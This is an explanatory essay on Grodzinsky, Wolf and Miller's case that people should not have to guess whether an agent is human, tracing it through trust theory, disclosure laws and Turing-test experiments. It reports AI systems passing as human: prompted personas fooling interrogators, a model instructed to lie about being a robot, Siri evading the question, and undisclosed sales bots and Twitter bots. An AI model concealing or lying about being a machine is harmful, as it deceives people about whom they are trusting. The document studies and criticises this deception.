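# "Why Turing Shouldn't Have to Guess": Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller on machines that pass as human

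## Turing's imitation game and the case against making people guess, 1950 to 2010

In "Why Turing Shouldn't Have to Guess", a computer ethics paper, Frances Grodzinsky, Marty Wolf and Keith Miller argue that people dealing with a machine should not have to guess whether it is human. The title alludes to the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which one player's task is to make that guess.

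### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" An answer would require definitions of "machine" and "think". Turing argued that if those definitions followed ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He therefore asked instead how well a machine could do in a certain game.

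Turing's imitation game is first played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator (C) sits in another. C knows the two only as X and Y and has to say which is the man. C may question both, and Turing's first example is a question about the length of X's hair. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C. Both type their replies so that C can't judge by tone of voice. A machine then takes A's part, and Turing asks whether C will be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

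The machine's task is to pass for human. Communicating only by text gives it a fair chance, because its face, body and voice would reveal it immediately, and Turing thought these had little to do with intellect. Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician and friend of Turing, said Turing's article was "propaganda" more than a contribution to philosophy. Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. On that account, the game was meant to persuade sceptics rather than to serve as a specification for a product.

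The name "Turing test" is now used for more than Turing's game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *The Turing Test*, says the phrase properly refers to Turing's own proposal, but it also records a more general use. In everyday talk, a machine "passes the Turing test" whenever someone takes it for a person, whether or not that person was playing the game. The problem the paper addresses arises when the person was not playing.

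### The authors and their paper

All three authors are computer scientists who write on ethics. Grodzinsky, of Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, received the 2025 Weizenbaum Award, a prize in information and computer ethics named after the creator of the early chatbot ELIZA. Miller is at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, and Wolf is professor emeritus at Bemidji State University in Minnesota. Miller's publication list includes more than fifteen peer-reviewed papers that the three wrote together between 2003 and 2024, on subjects from open-source software to generative AI.

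Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller call these machines "artificial agents". The definition they adopted in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) covers anything nonhuman that acts autonomously, exchanges information or effects with its surroundings, and adapts in response to those exchanges and to its own internal state. The adaptation can be as small as a change in the value of one variable or as large as a program rewriting its own code. They accept that something might act as an agent without adapting, but consider adaptive agents more interesting for ethics. An agent doesn't have to resemble a person, so a search engine's web crawler and a robot with a human face both qualify.

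"Why Turing Shouldn't Have to Guess" probably dates from 2009 and was likely presented at the fifth Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy conference, held at the University of Tokyo on October 1 and 2, 2009. Reynolds and Cassinelli (2009) edited the proceedings, *AP-CAP 2009*. The paper's venue, year and order of authors are unconfirmed. Its subject would have suited the conference, whose announcement (IACAP, *AP-CAP 2009*) lists as a keynote speaker Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, a roboticist known for androids that closely resemble living people. A search found no copy of the paper, so the argument below is a reconstruction from other works by Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller.

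### The argument for disclosure

The argument starts from a forecast by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011), in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, that telling humans from machines would become an everyday problem once artificial agents could "routinely pass a Turing Test". They observed that in a small subset of interactions by computer, people already could not easily tell whether the other party was a machine, such as when a program writes an email that seems to come from one particular person to another. They expected phone calls to follow soon. They thought humanoid robots that could pass for human in person were further off, but saw no decisive reason why they should be impossible.

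Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that this matters to the person at the other end because trust involves risk, and the risk grows the less one knows about the other party. Whether that party is human is important to know, since humans and software let people down in different ways. People tend to change gradually, while a program can change abruptly, even several times during one slow conversation with a human. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that someone who cannot identify an agent, or tell which version of it they are dealing with, runs an increased risk in trusting it. Their point is about telling one agent from another, but it applies at least as strongly to telling an agent from a person. A caller who mistakes a program for a clerk will judge it by their experience of clerks, much of which will not apply.

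Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller also give a simpler reason, though only briefly. People may be more comfortable with a human, or at least with knowing as much as possible about whom or what they are dealing with. This reason applies even if mistaking a machine for a human causes no harm.

Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller consistently place the duty to disclose on the developer, meaning anyone who designs, implements or deploys the agent. Their 2008 paper laid the groundwork in a reply to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who had argued that computers are or may soon be moral agents. It distinguished the user's view of an agent from the designer's view, and imagined the agent's behaviour as governed by a table. If the agent cannot modify the table, it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can modify the whole table and can in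 some sense learn and form intentions, the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility. In 2011 they added that an agent's seeming autonomy may mask the role of the people who launched it, but does not absolve them.

The distinction between the two views also suggests why the duty to disclose should fall on developers, although this step is an inference. The interrogator in Turing's game has only the user's view and must guess from the replies, and may guess wrong even after careful questioning. A developer has the designer's view, so they know the answer for certain and can easily disclose it.

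It is much less clear when disclosure is due. The 2011 article describes a way of coping in which humans and machines use a single protocol for all their dealings, so nobody needs to guess which kind of partner they have. The authors call this "elegantly simple" but note that it gives up the much faster dealings possible between machines that recognise each other, and the comfort humans take in knowing. They plainly lean towards knowing, but they do not require every agent to announce itself at the start of every encounter. They ask whether people should learn that an agent they have come to trust has changed, call this the fundamental normative question, and leave it open. They also present openness about identity and versions as a strategy for developers who choose to earn trust honestly, and note that developers could choose deception instead. The earlier paper's title, with its flat "shouldn't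 have to", makes a stronger claim than anything the 2011 article says about disclosure.

Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller are firmer about transparency. In their view, a developer should build a system so that people can find out what standards it applies and how it arrives at a decision. It is hard to see how a developer could explain to a customer how a program reaches its decisions while hiding that it is a program. The demand for transparency therefore implies a duty of disclosure, at least where the agent makes decisions that affect the person dealing with it.

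Exceptions to the ban are the least documented part of the record. Grodzinsky and colleagues allow that a company may treat the details of an agent's decision-making as a trade secret, in which case regulators or consultants could inspect them instead of the public. That would hardly excuse concealing that the agent is artificial, since this fact is seldom much of a secret to protect. *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust* (2015), a later paper by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, examines when a developer may deceive, so by then at least they did not treat the ban as self-evidently absolute.

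### The judge and the customer

The complaint may be less against Turing than against what others have made of his game. The title casts Turing as the one who has to guess, which suggests sympathy more than blame. Miller seems to have no quarrel with the game itself. According to a list of his talks and demonstrations, he gave a Turing test demonstration at the St. Louis Science Center in April 2014, and in April 2022 he helped run a game there called "Find the Fake Face" for an April Fools' event. This evidence is indirect and concerns one of the three authors, but it fits the 2011 article, where the Turing test appears only as a marker of how good machines might become.

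In "Why Turing Shouldn't Have to Guess", Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller criticize human likeness as a design goal. Making an agent more like a human usually makes the software more complex, and complexity causes faults. They would rather have agents that are "boringly predictable". Imitating a human well is all it takes to succeed in Turing's game, but they regard that ability as a likely source of unreliability in a product.

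The two settings differ mainly in consent. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the players is a machine, has agreed to let it try to fool them, has nothing to do but ask questions, and has a human player for comparison. A customer who rings a bank has none of these advantages and may not suspect that there is anything to guess. In a 2018 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Smerity drew the same contrast between a magician and a pickpocket. The magician's audience knows that the laws of physics still hold, while the pickpocket uses some of the same techniques on people who would never have allowed it if they had known.

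Turing's game works only if the interrogator doesn't know at the start which player is the machine. A customer who knows they are dealing with a machine can still query a bill, and gains nothing from not knowing. This is a good reason to think that one can demand disclosure in commerce without finding fault with Turing.

The contrast remains even once everybody knows that a voice on the phone may be synthetic. Callers are then forewarned, much as the interrogator is, but they haven't agreed to be fooled, just as people who know that pickpockets work in crowds haven't consented to lose their wallets. They have also taken on the interrogator's work without wanting it. Human clerks lose something too, because a clerk whom callers suspect of being a program can't settle the matter by claiming to be human. Turing noticed the same problem for B, who could protest "I am the woman, don't listen to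 him!" but would gain nothing by it, because A could make the same protest.

A more serious difficulty is that consent and risk support duties to disclose of different strengths. If nondisclosure is wrong because it enlists people in a game they never agreed to play, then it is wrong in every encounter, even when somebody only wants to know when a shop closes. If it is wrong because people run a risk by trusting what they cannot identify, the duty grows with the stakes and is very weak in the shop example. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller's surviving argument is mostly about risk, although their paper's title sounds more like the argument from consent.

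### Miller's column

Miller returned to the subject alone in January 2010, in a two-page column for the magazine *IT Professional*. *It's Not Nice to Fool Humans* (Miller, 2010) is about computers that fool people into thinking they are interacting with a human. Its premise is that IT professionals will design, develop and deploy such machines, and so should think through the ethics of doing it. The joint papers assign responsibility in the same way, but the column goes further than a conference paper for philosophers by addressing the people who would have to act on it. Its stated purpose is more modest, since Miller sets out to explore ethical ramifications rather than announce a rule, and "not nice" is a mild reproach.

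The two titles also imply different prohibitions. Fooling someone requires an act, such as giving a program a human name and practised hesitations in its speech, but a person may have to guess even when nobody has done anything like that. Suppose a company's chat window shows no name or photograph and answers in brisk, neutral sentences. Its developer has not set out to fool anyone, and a programmer who followed only the column's title could leave the window as it is. Customers would still not know whether they were typing to a person, and by the standard in the joint paper's title, the developer should tell them.

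## How disclosure fits the authors' work on trust and deception, 2011 to 2020

A programmer whose chat program doesn't disclose that it is a machine has not lied to anyone, so any wrong in the omission has to come from its effect on the customer. Grodzinsky and colleagues described that effect in their 2011 article *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, which treats ignorance about the other party as a problem of trust. They wrote it for the developers who could remove that ignorance.

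### The 2011 model of trust

The article takes its outline of trust from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. Trust is a decision to delegate to another party something that matters for one's own goal. The truster expects to gain and accepts a risk, which is greater when the truster knows less about the other party. The trustee may not know it is being trusted. Good outcomes encourage the truster to continue.

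Either party in a trust relationship can be a machine. Grodzinsky and colleagues claim only that a program can behave in ways that look like trust to an outside observer, not that it experiences trust. For example, a program that buys goods online should weigh a seller's reliability as well as the price. Its developer then has to define in code a judgment that human shoppers make without defining it.

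The model borrows its structure from object-oriented programming, in which a programmer defines a general class and then narrower classes that inherit its features and add their own. The general class is trust, and it includes social norms and recommendations from others because these influence trust both online and in person. The narrower classes are face-to-face trust, which adds physical closeness, and e-trust, which develops through digital communication. Any trust that results when a robot speaks aloud to someone in the same room is face-to-face trust, even if the robot has no face, but any that results when the same robot telephones that person is e-trust.

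A more detailed version, which Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had outlined in an earlier extended abstract, also sorts trust by whether the truster and the trustee are each human or artificial. There are eight types, because the contact in each case can be physical or electronic.

| Who trusts whom | Physical contact | Electronic contact |
|---|---|---|
| A human trusts a human | A child trusts her mother to feed her | Two people deal with each other by email |
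| A human trusts an artificial agent | A person relies on a robot in the same room | A person relies on a web bot |
| An artificial agent trusts a human | A robot relies on a person beside it | A web bot relies on a person it deals with online |
| An artificial agent trusts an artificial agent | Two robots communicate in sign language | Two web bots communicate over the Internet |

The type is only a starting point, and the developer must also describe the social and technical setting. A three-year-old who trusts her mother to feed her and a forty-year-old who trusts her employer to pay her belong to the same type but have little else in common. Trust as people traditionally understand it, between humans who meet in person, fills one of the table's eight cells, and Grodzinsky and colleagues regard it as the main source of everyone's experience of trust.

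### A customer who can't place the other party

Suppose a customer asks in a shop's text chat whether she may return a coat after the deadline. The reply is yes, and she posts the coat. She is human and the contact is electronic, but because the shop hasn't disclosed whether a clerk or a program answered, she can't tell which of two types of trust she is in, or which part of her experience to draw on. A clerk who gave her good advice last month will probably give good advice today, but if the advice came from a program, the shop may have replaced that program since.

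The model has no cell for a trustee whose kind is unknown. It classifies the parties by what they are, so the customer is in one of the two cells even if she doesn't know which. The model could include her ignorance only as part of the setting. This is less of a defect than it seems, because the model is a tool for developers, who know which cell applies. But it means the model can show what the customer lacks without establishing that anyone owes it to her.

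Grodzinsky and colleagues ask whether the notion of e-trust should change when people don't know whether the other party is human. They first consider a "species-independent" approach, which judges every partner by its actions, whatever it is made of. A customer who followed this approach would not need disclosure. They doubt the approach is adequate, because humans and artificial agents differ and an account of trust should reflect those differences where it can.

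The same choice comes up at the end of the article, in the discussion of a single protocol for humans and machines. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller expect speed to reveal some machines, but that clue disappears in email and other exchanges where nobody expects an immediate reply. With such a protocol, the coat's owner would know how to conduct the exchange but not how much to rely on last month's advice.

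### Identity and transparency

Studies of trust between people often look for certain qualities in the trusted person. McKnight and Chervany surveyed how scholars use the word "trust" and listed benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability. Grodzinsky and colleagues keep predictability and treat competence in a machine as reliability. They don't include benevolence and honesty as traits of the machine, but allow that both may matter in its designer. The article hardly argues for this choice, but it fits the three authors' reluctance to call such machines moral agents. If a machine has no will of its own, its accurate answers are evidence of honesty in someone else, such as its designer.

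Their best example of trust in machines supports this division. Since the early days of the web, site owners could use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines' crawlers to stay out of parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary. A 2007 study found the file on more than 38 per cent of the sites it examined, and later research counted 2.2 million such files. Grodzinsky and colleagues suggest that the owners first trusted the crawlers' programmers and then extended that trust to the crawlers. When crawlers ignored the file, some owners tried to shame the people who had deployed them.

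The article replaces benevolence and honesty with identity and transparency. Identity mainly concerns which agent, and which version of it, a person is dealing with. Taddeo's measure of trustworthiness between programs shows why versions matter. She counts an agent as trustworthy if the share of its past actions towards a similar goal that succeeded exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a booking program got 980 of 1,000 requests right, and its replacement has so far got 10 of 20 right. A truster who can't see the change counts 990 successes in 1,020, or about 97 per cent. The program still passes a threshold of 95 per cent, although the version now in use has got half its requests wrong.

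Knowing the version is different from knowing that the other party is a machine. A chatbot can announce on every screen that it is a program while its developer changes it every night without notice. An online correspondent who has used one name for years may be easy to recognise even though nobody is sure whether it is human. Telling users that an agent is a program does not tell them its version. A published version history, however, does show that the agent is software, so a developer who fully met the article's standard for identity would also have disclosed the agent's nature.

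Identity is also harder to supply. Grodzinsky and colleagues consider a program easiest to trust when it runs on the truster's own secure computer and doesn't modify its own code. When many people rely on a single agent running elsewhere, one change can make all their experience with it out of date, and the agent can exploit what they still believe about it. The authors ask how much an agent can change before a reasonable person should stop relying on its record, but they don't set a threshold. A developer can say whether an agent is a machine without answering that question.

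Transparency concerns how the agent reaches its decisions. In the article's example, a program that learned from data gathered during a deep recession refuses an applicant a loan. The applicant may be able to appeal to a human. At worst, the program's decision is final and nobody can explain what its neural network did. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that people should not trust systems whose decision-making is hidden. They are hopeful that such systems can be made more open, because the formal nature of software allows a transparency that human minds do not.

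That hope depends on the kind of software. The article calls for limits on neural networks, and the chatbots that now pass most easily for human are neural networks. When a developer can't explain a system's decision, disclosure can't replace the explanation, but it can still warn the customer that she is relying on such a system. This is a reason to insist on disclosure more firmly when transparency fails.

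### Human likeness and reliability

Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that robots may deserve less trust as they become more like people, although some roboticists assume that people will trust such robots more. They point to the complexity that imitation requires and to adaptability. Humans adapt well but can also be capricious, and a developer who lets a program rewrite itself to make it adaptable may make it capricious too. They think testing such a program for every change it might make is impractical, and probably impossible in any reasonable time.

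The roboticists' assumption is about how much people will trust agents that seem human, while the reply is mostly about how much people should trust them. Both could be right, in which case human likeness would attract trust to the agents that least deserve it, and disclosure would be most useful for those agents. The reply also covers less than it first seems to, because some human features, such as a first name and a photograph, add almost nothing to a program's complexity. The charge of unreliability hardly applies to them, so the objection has to be that they mislead people.

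### Masquerading as human

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2015) took up that objection in *Behind the Mask*, a journal article that followed a 2012 conference paper of the same name. In the conference paper, they say that a machine masquerades when a person in a given context can't tell whether it is human. The definition covers both a machine built to lie when asked what it is and one that pretends only until someone asks. Deception usually means deliberately causing or sustaining a false belief, and a customer who is merely unsure has no false belief. But she still faces a masquerade, so the definition covers the silent chat window whatever its programmer intended.

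In the paper, Miller and colleagues also describe Turing's imitation game as a masquerade, but they do not object to it. They are concerned about what happens when developers release masquerading machines among people who are not running a test.

To judge those cases, they use the information ethics of Luciano Floridi, who treats people, robots and software as informational entities that can suffer moral harm. On this theory, an action is evil if it damages or impoverishes such entities in a way that leaves the whole environment of information, the "infosphere", worse off. Miller and colleagues conclude that whether a masquerade is evil depends on how someone deploys the machine. A robot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a museum is benign, but one that poses as a bank customer in order to rob the bank is not.

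The paper's main point is that a machine passing as human can lead people to decide badly even when it behaves well. Most such cases involve neither theatre nor robbery. A considerate Twitter user might agonise over unfollowing an account for fear of hurting its feelings, when the account is a program and has none. In a burning office, rescuers might spend time saving robots they take for people while humans die. Someone who takes a robot for a person also wrongly believes, on Floridi's account, that it can be morally responsible. Floridi allows that a robot can be accountable for an action, but he reserves moral responsibility for humans, and possibly for groups that include them.

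Programs that pose as people online burden even the people they don't fool, because websites respond by making visitors solve Captchas, small puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human. Miller and colleagues contrast this with robots.txt, under which machines were the ones supposed to follow the rules. With Captchas, a human has to convince a machine, which reverses the complaint in the title "Why Turing Shouldn't Have to Guess".

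*Behind the Mask* also calls for more than a single notice. The sociologist Sherry Turkle studied elderly people, many in nursing homes, who had received robot babies and pets, and found them so attached that she could not take the robots back at the end. One said of a robot, "She listens to me". Miller and colleagues infer that people who know a device is a machine can gradually stop taking that into account, and that even regular reminders may not register. They still conclude that building a robot that can pass for human in person is ethically sound only if users can be made aware of what it is and told "again and again". A developer who wants a perfect imitation has little reason to add such reminders, because they spoil the effect.

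Turkle's example supports the worry by showing that knowing what a robot pet is may not loosen a person's attachment to it. But it offers no evidence that reminders would, and the attachment need not involve any mistake about what the pet is. The case for reminders is stronger when a user has to make a decision that depends on whether something is a person or a machine, as the rescuers in the burning office do.

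### When a developer may deceive

In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, Grodzinsky and colleagues examine when deception is permissible. The paper appeared online in February 2014 and in print in March 2015, a month after the journal version of *Behind the Mask*. In the abstract, they ask what deception is, when a developer may build it into a product, and whether developers are using it to gain trust. They also ask whether trust that comes from technological "enchantment" is warranted. "Enchantment" seems to fit the nursing-home residents, who had stopped treating their robots as devices even though they weren't misinformed about them.

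In *Behind the Mask*, the same three authors accept deception in entertainment, scientific experiments and educational displays because its overall results are good. They also imagine a future home for patients with dementia who are too dangerous for human carers. If believing that their robot carers are human calms the patients, the deception may be ethically positive. The people who run the home know that the carers are robots, so this exception excuses concealment only from the patients.

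Their most revealing exception is a real experiment in which the researchers Nanis, Pearce and Hwang released programs on Twitter that behaved like ordinary users and gained an average of 62 followers each. The researchers wanted to find out whether a program could bring people into contact with one another, and the evidence suggested that it could. Miller and colleagues call the programs deceptive but not evil, because the programs created connections that Twitter users seem to want. They say the same of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but the cases differ because Apple sells Siri as software, so its users don't have to guess whether it is human, while the Twitter followers had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

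Treating these cases alike makes sense only if results matter more than consent. By 2012 the authors plainly relied more on risk than on consent as grounds for disclosure. If they carried that reasoning into the 2015 paper, disclosure is a strong default that a developer can override by showing enough benefit. Miller and colleagues see a downside even in the good cases, because every accepted deception makes unacceptable ones easier to commit. For example, a robot that comforts patients could later use the same skills to sell them things.

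A default of this kind requires less than the earlier paper's title implies. It is also weak in practice because the person weighing the benefits is usually the developer, who gains from the deception and may sincerely overrate its value to others. Museum visitors can judge the Lincoln robot for themselves, but Twitter followers can't object to a machine they believe is human. The exceptions are most convincing where someone other than the developer knows about the deception and can stop it.

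### The 2020 chapter and the objection to "trust"

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf returned to the subject in *Trust in Artificial Agents* (2020), a chapter on the philosophy of trust in artificial intelligence in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*. It appears in the part called "Whom to Trust?", alongside chapters on trust in oneself, other people and institutions. Other philosophers' references to the chapter suggest continuity with their 2011 work. Ess, in the same handbook, links the chapter to Taddeo's rationalistic account of trust. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, cites it as an example of work that allows for trust in AI applications.

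Koskinen mentions *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* in order to disagree with it. Scientists depend on one another's knowledge, and on the view she considers, they manage this through relationships of trust between responsible agents. AI applications are not responsible agents, so scientists can only rely on them, and rely on them blindly where nobody can see how they work. The paper would address blind reliance with transparency. It offers less on responsibility, since it holds that a program can be trusted without requiring the program to be responsible for anything.

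*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what trust is for. Trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to others because a trustee may respond to being counted on. Animals and institutions could respond in this way, but narrow AI systems, which are built for limited tasks, cannot. People should therefore place their trust in those who can respond to it and be held responsible.

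This objection counts against the model's vocabulary more than against disclosure. On the 2011 account, a customer who mistakes a program for a clerk misjudges her risk. If the critics are right, her mistake is worse, because she is counting on a response that the program can't give. Grodzinsky and colleagues had partly anticipated this view when they left honesty and benevolence to the designer. The objection also implies that a notice with only the words "you are chatting with a machine" is incomplete. The customer learns from it not to place her trust in the machine, but she still needs to know who deployed it and will answer for what it told her about the coat.

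## Disclosure laws, experiments and objections, 2015 to 2026

In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed making disclosure a legal duty. The name recalls Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh admits that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he defends its principle that the public has a right to a warning until society has adjusted to a new technology.

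Walsh's law would have two requirements. Designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The second requirement is stricter than anything in Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller's surviving argument, which left open when disclosure is due. Walsh also means it to protect machines, so that a program negotiating for a car buyer could determine whether the dealer is a person or another program. The first requirement is closer to their dislike of human likeness as a design goal, since a program with a human name and a chatty manner might breach it even after announcing what it is. Walsh cites none of their work in his four references, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

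Walsh applied the proposal to existing products. When he asked Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Walsh accepts that hardly anyone believes Siri is human, but he calls the evasion a dangerous precedent and worries about more trusting users, such as a five-year-old whose doll answers questions through Siri. Miller and colleagues had judged Siri more leniently. In online poker, the reason for disclosure is fairness. A bot never tires and computes odds accurately, so other players would want to know they are facing one even if it never lies about its identity.

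Walsh concedes that a machine posing as human might make interactive fiction more engaging or be a better companion for elderly people, but he thinks the dangers outweigh these benefits and proposes no exceptions. He allows that society may drop the law once artificial intelligence is normal, as Britain dropped the red flag in 1896. The argument from risk, however, favours keeping it, because strangers are more likely to be machines once machines are common, and someone who can't tell which they are dealing with still has as much to lose.

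One of Walsh's anecdotes suggests a benefit of requiring every machine to identify itself. A friend asked him how a self-service checkout recognised fruit, and Walsh guessed that an algorithm classified it by colour and shape. The friend then pointed to a screen that showed a human operator doing the work, so Walsh had mistaken a person for a machine. Under a universal rule, people could infer from silence that they were dealing with a human, and clerks whom callers suspect of being programs would not have to prove that they are human.

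### California and the European Union

The laws that followed are narrower. California's bot law, passed in September 2018, took effect on July 1, 2019. The law firm Cooley, in *California Regulates Online Bots*, describes it as the first in the United States to regulate online bots directly. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, a person who uses a bot breaks the law only if they intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity, do so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and are trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

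Suppose a shop's chat program calls itself Emma and sells a customer a scarf, which it describes truthfully. The shop meant her to think Emma was a person, but on a plain reading it has not broken California's law, because it did not deceive her about the scarf. The shop would run even less legal risk if the program had no name, because it could then say that it never intended to mislead anyone. The law covers a bot posing as a person only when the pose is used for fraud, whereas Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller object whenever the customer has to guess whether she is talking to a machine. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account, which seems to leave out ordinary phone calls.

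EFF, a digital rights group, worked with the bill's sponsor to cut a provision that it argued would have threatened online anonymity and led to the removal of lawful posts by humans. Enforcing any disclosure law raises the same worry, because people who post anonymously may have to prove that they are not bots. Enforcement in California is light. Individuals can't sue under the law, and fines go up to $2,500 per violation, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). A bill to amend the law, LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

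California went further that year with Senate Bill 243, a separate law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026. An operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one, whatever the operator intended. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, remind the user of this at least every three hours during continued use. This comes close to the repeated reminders that Miller and colleagues wanted, though only for one kind of program.

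The disclosure duty in the European Union's AI Act doesn't depend on intent either. The European Commission's *Article 50* places this duty on providers, the companies that supply AI systems under their own name. They must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the purpose as letting people make informed decisions, which is close to the trust-based reason Grodzinsky and colleagues gave.

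The Commission has published non-binding guidelines on what counts as disclosure. According to DLA Piper (2026), the notice must be specific and appear at the point of interaction, so a provider can't rely on a line in the terms and conditions, a general website banner about AI, or calling the program an "assistant". The guidelines also cover AI agents that act for a user and may encounter other people. William Fry, a law firm, reads them as requiring disclosure wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable.

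Article 50(1) has two exceptions. A provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* advises reading this exception narrowly. The law may also authorise systems that detect or investigate crime to operate without disclosure, but not systems that the public uses to report crimes.

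The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that legislators signed the month before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), postponed other parts of the Act. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay doesn't apply to systems that interact directly with people. It applies to the separate duty to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video. Generative systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

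| | Who must disclose | When | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller | Anyone who designs, implements or deploys the agent | They leave this open | Deceptions with good overall results |
| Walsh | The system itself, by its designer's work | At the start of any interaction | None |
| California's 2018 bot law | The person who uses the bot | When that person would otherwise be using a false identity to deceive someone about a sale or a vote | Every other use of a bot |
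| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider | At the point of interaction | Obvious cases and authorised police systems |

Under either law, the lack of a disclosure doesn't show whether an account is a person or a machine. In California, an unmarked account may be a lawful bot. In the EU, it may be a person, a police program, or a machine whose provider thought it was obviously a machine.

### Whether people can still tell

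The number of machines covered by the exception for obvious machines depends on how well people can spot them. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, measured this in experiments whose first results they released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. The participants played 1,023 games, and the machines included current language models and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

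Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, 56 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA only 23 per cent of the time, so they were not simply guessing. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to convince people that it was human but given no persona, its rate fell to 36 per cent. Much of the disguise therefore came from how somebody chose to set up the program, which is a good reason to hold developers responsible for it.

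Interrogators still did poorly when given more time, choosing GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of 396 further fifteen-minute games. People who knew more about language models or often used chatbots did no better than others.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because Finnish is scarcer in training data and its everyday form differs markedly from its formal one. In May 2026, 36 participants questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Their most common clue was colloquial Finnish, which they treated as a sign of a human in 23 separate assessments, only two of which were correct. The experimenters helped the model by telling it how long the human's answer was, which removed length as a possible clue.

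GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, did much worse in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), where 36 of 37 interrogators identified it. Participants sat in separate rooms in New Zealand and could talk for as long as they liked. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models may have passed elsewhere because of short time limits. But the Finnish games had no limit either, and game length did not predict accuracy in the New Zealand data. A more likely explanation is the model and its instructions to write formally in at most two sentences.

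Like Turing's interrogator, the people in all these experiments knew there was a machine to find. Customers usually don't, so the results probably overstate how often people would notice a machine in ordinary life. The results also support the Commission's narrow reading of "obvious", at least for text.

A weaker rule would require a machine to disclose that it is not human only when someone asks. For *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), Gros, Li and Yu put 100 phrasings of "Are you a robot?" to Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant in January 2021. Alexa confirmed that it was not human 15 times and Google Assistant 35 times. Those versions are long out of date, and failing to recognise a question is different from lying. But a developer can also instruct a program to lie, as in the Finnish test, and the rule would help only people who already suspect they are talking to a machine.

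### When disclosure makes things worse

Companies can lose sales by disclosing that a caller is a machine. In 2019 the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from human workers or from a voice program. When the program didn't disclose what it was, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80 per cent. Customers who knew were curt with the program and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, cite similar research on chatbots, in which people were briefer and less polite with machines and more willing to end the conversation.

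The same year, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar drawback to disclosure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each can gain more by exploiting the other. The researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, whether they were playing against a human or a bot. The bots drew more cooperation than humans did, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing against bots. Experiencing a bot's cooperation did not overcome participants' bias against it. Other studies have had more mixed results, and according to Gros and colleagues, some found that disclosure increased trust.

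One reply is that a benefit that disappears on disclosure was never legitimate, because it depended on a false belief. This is mostly right for the sales calls. The company bore the loss, and customers who refused were making the decision that disclosure is supposed to let them make. But they may also have underrated the program. If so, disclosure corrected their belief about who was calling but not their poor estimate of what the caller could do.

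The cooperation game is harder to dismiss, because mutual cooperation benefits the deceived player too. It could qualify as an exception under the reasoning that Miller and colleagues applied to helpful deceptions, but not on grounds of consent, since a player who believed a false label had not agreed to play with a machine. The better remedy for a mistaken prejudice is evidence about the bot, such as a published record of how it has treated earlier partners. This might not restore all the lost cooperation, but it would not require anyone to hide that the player is a bot.

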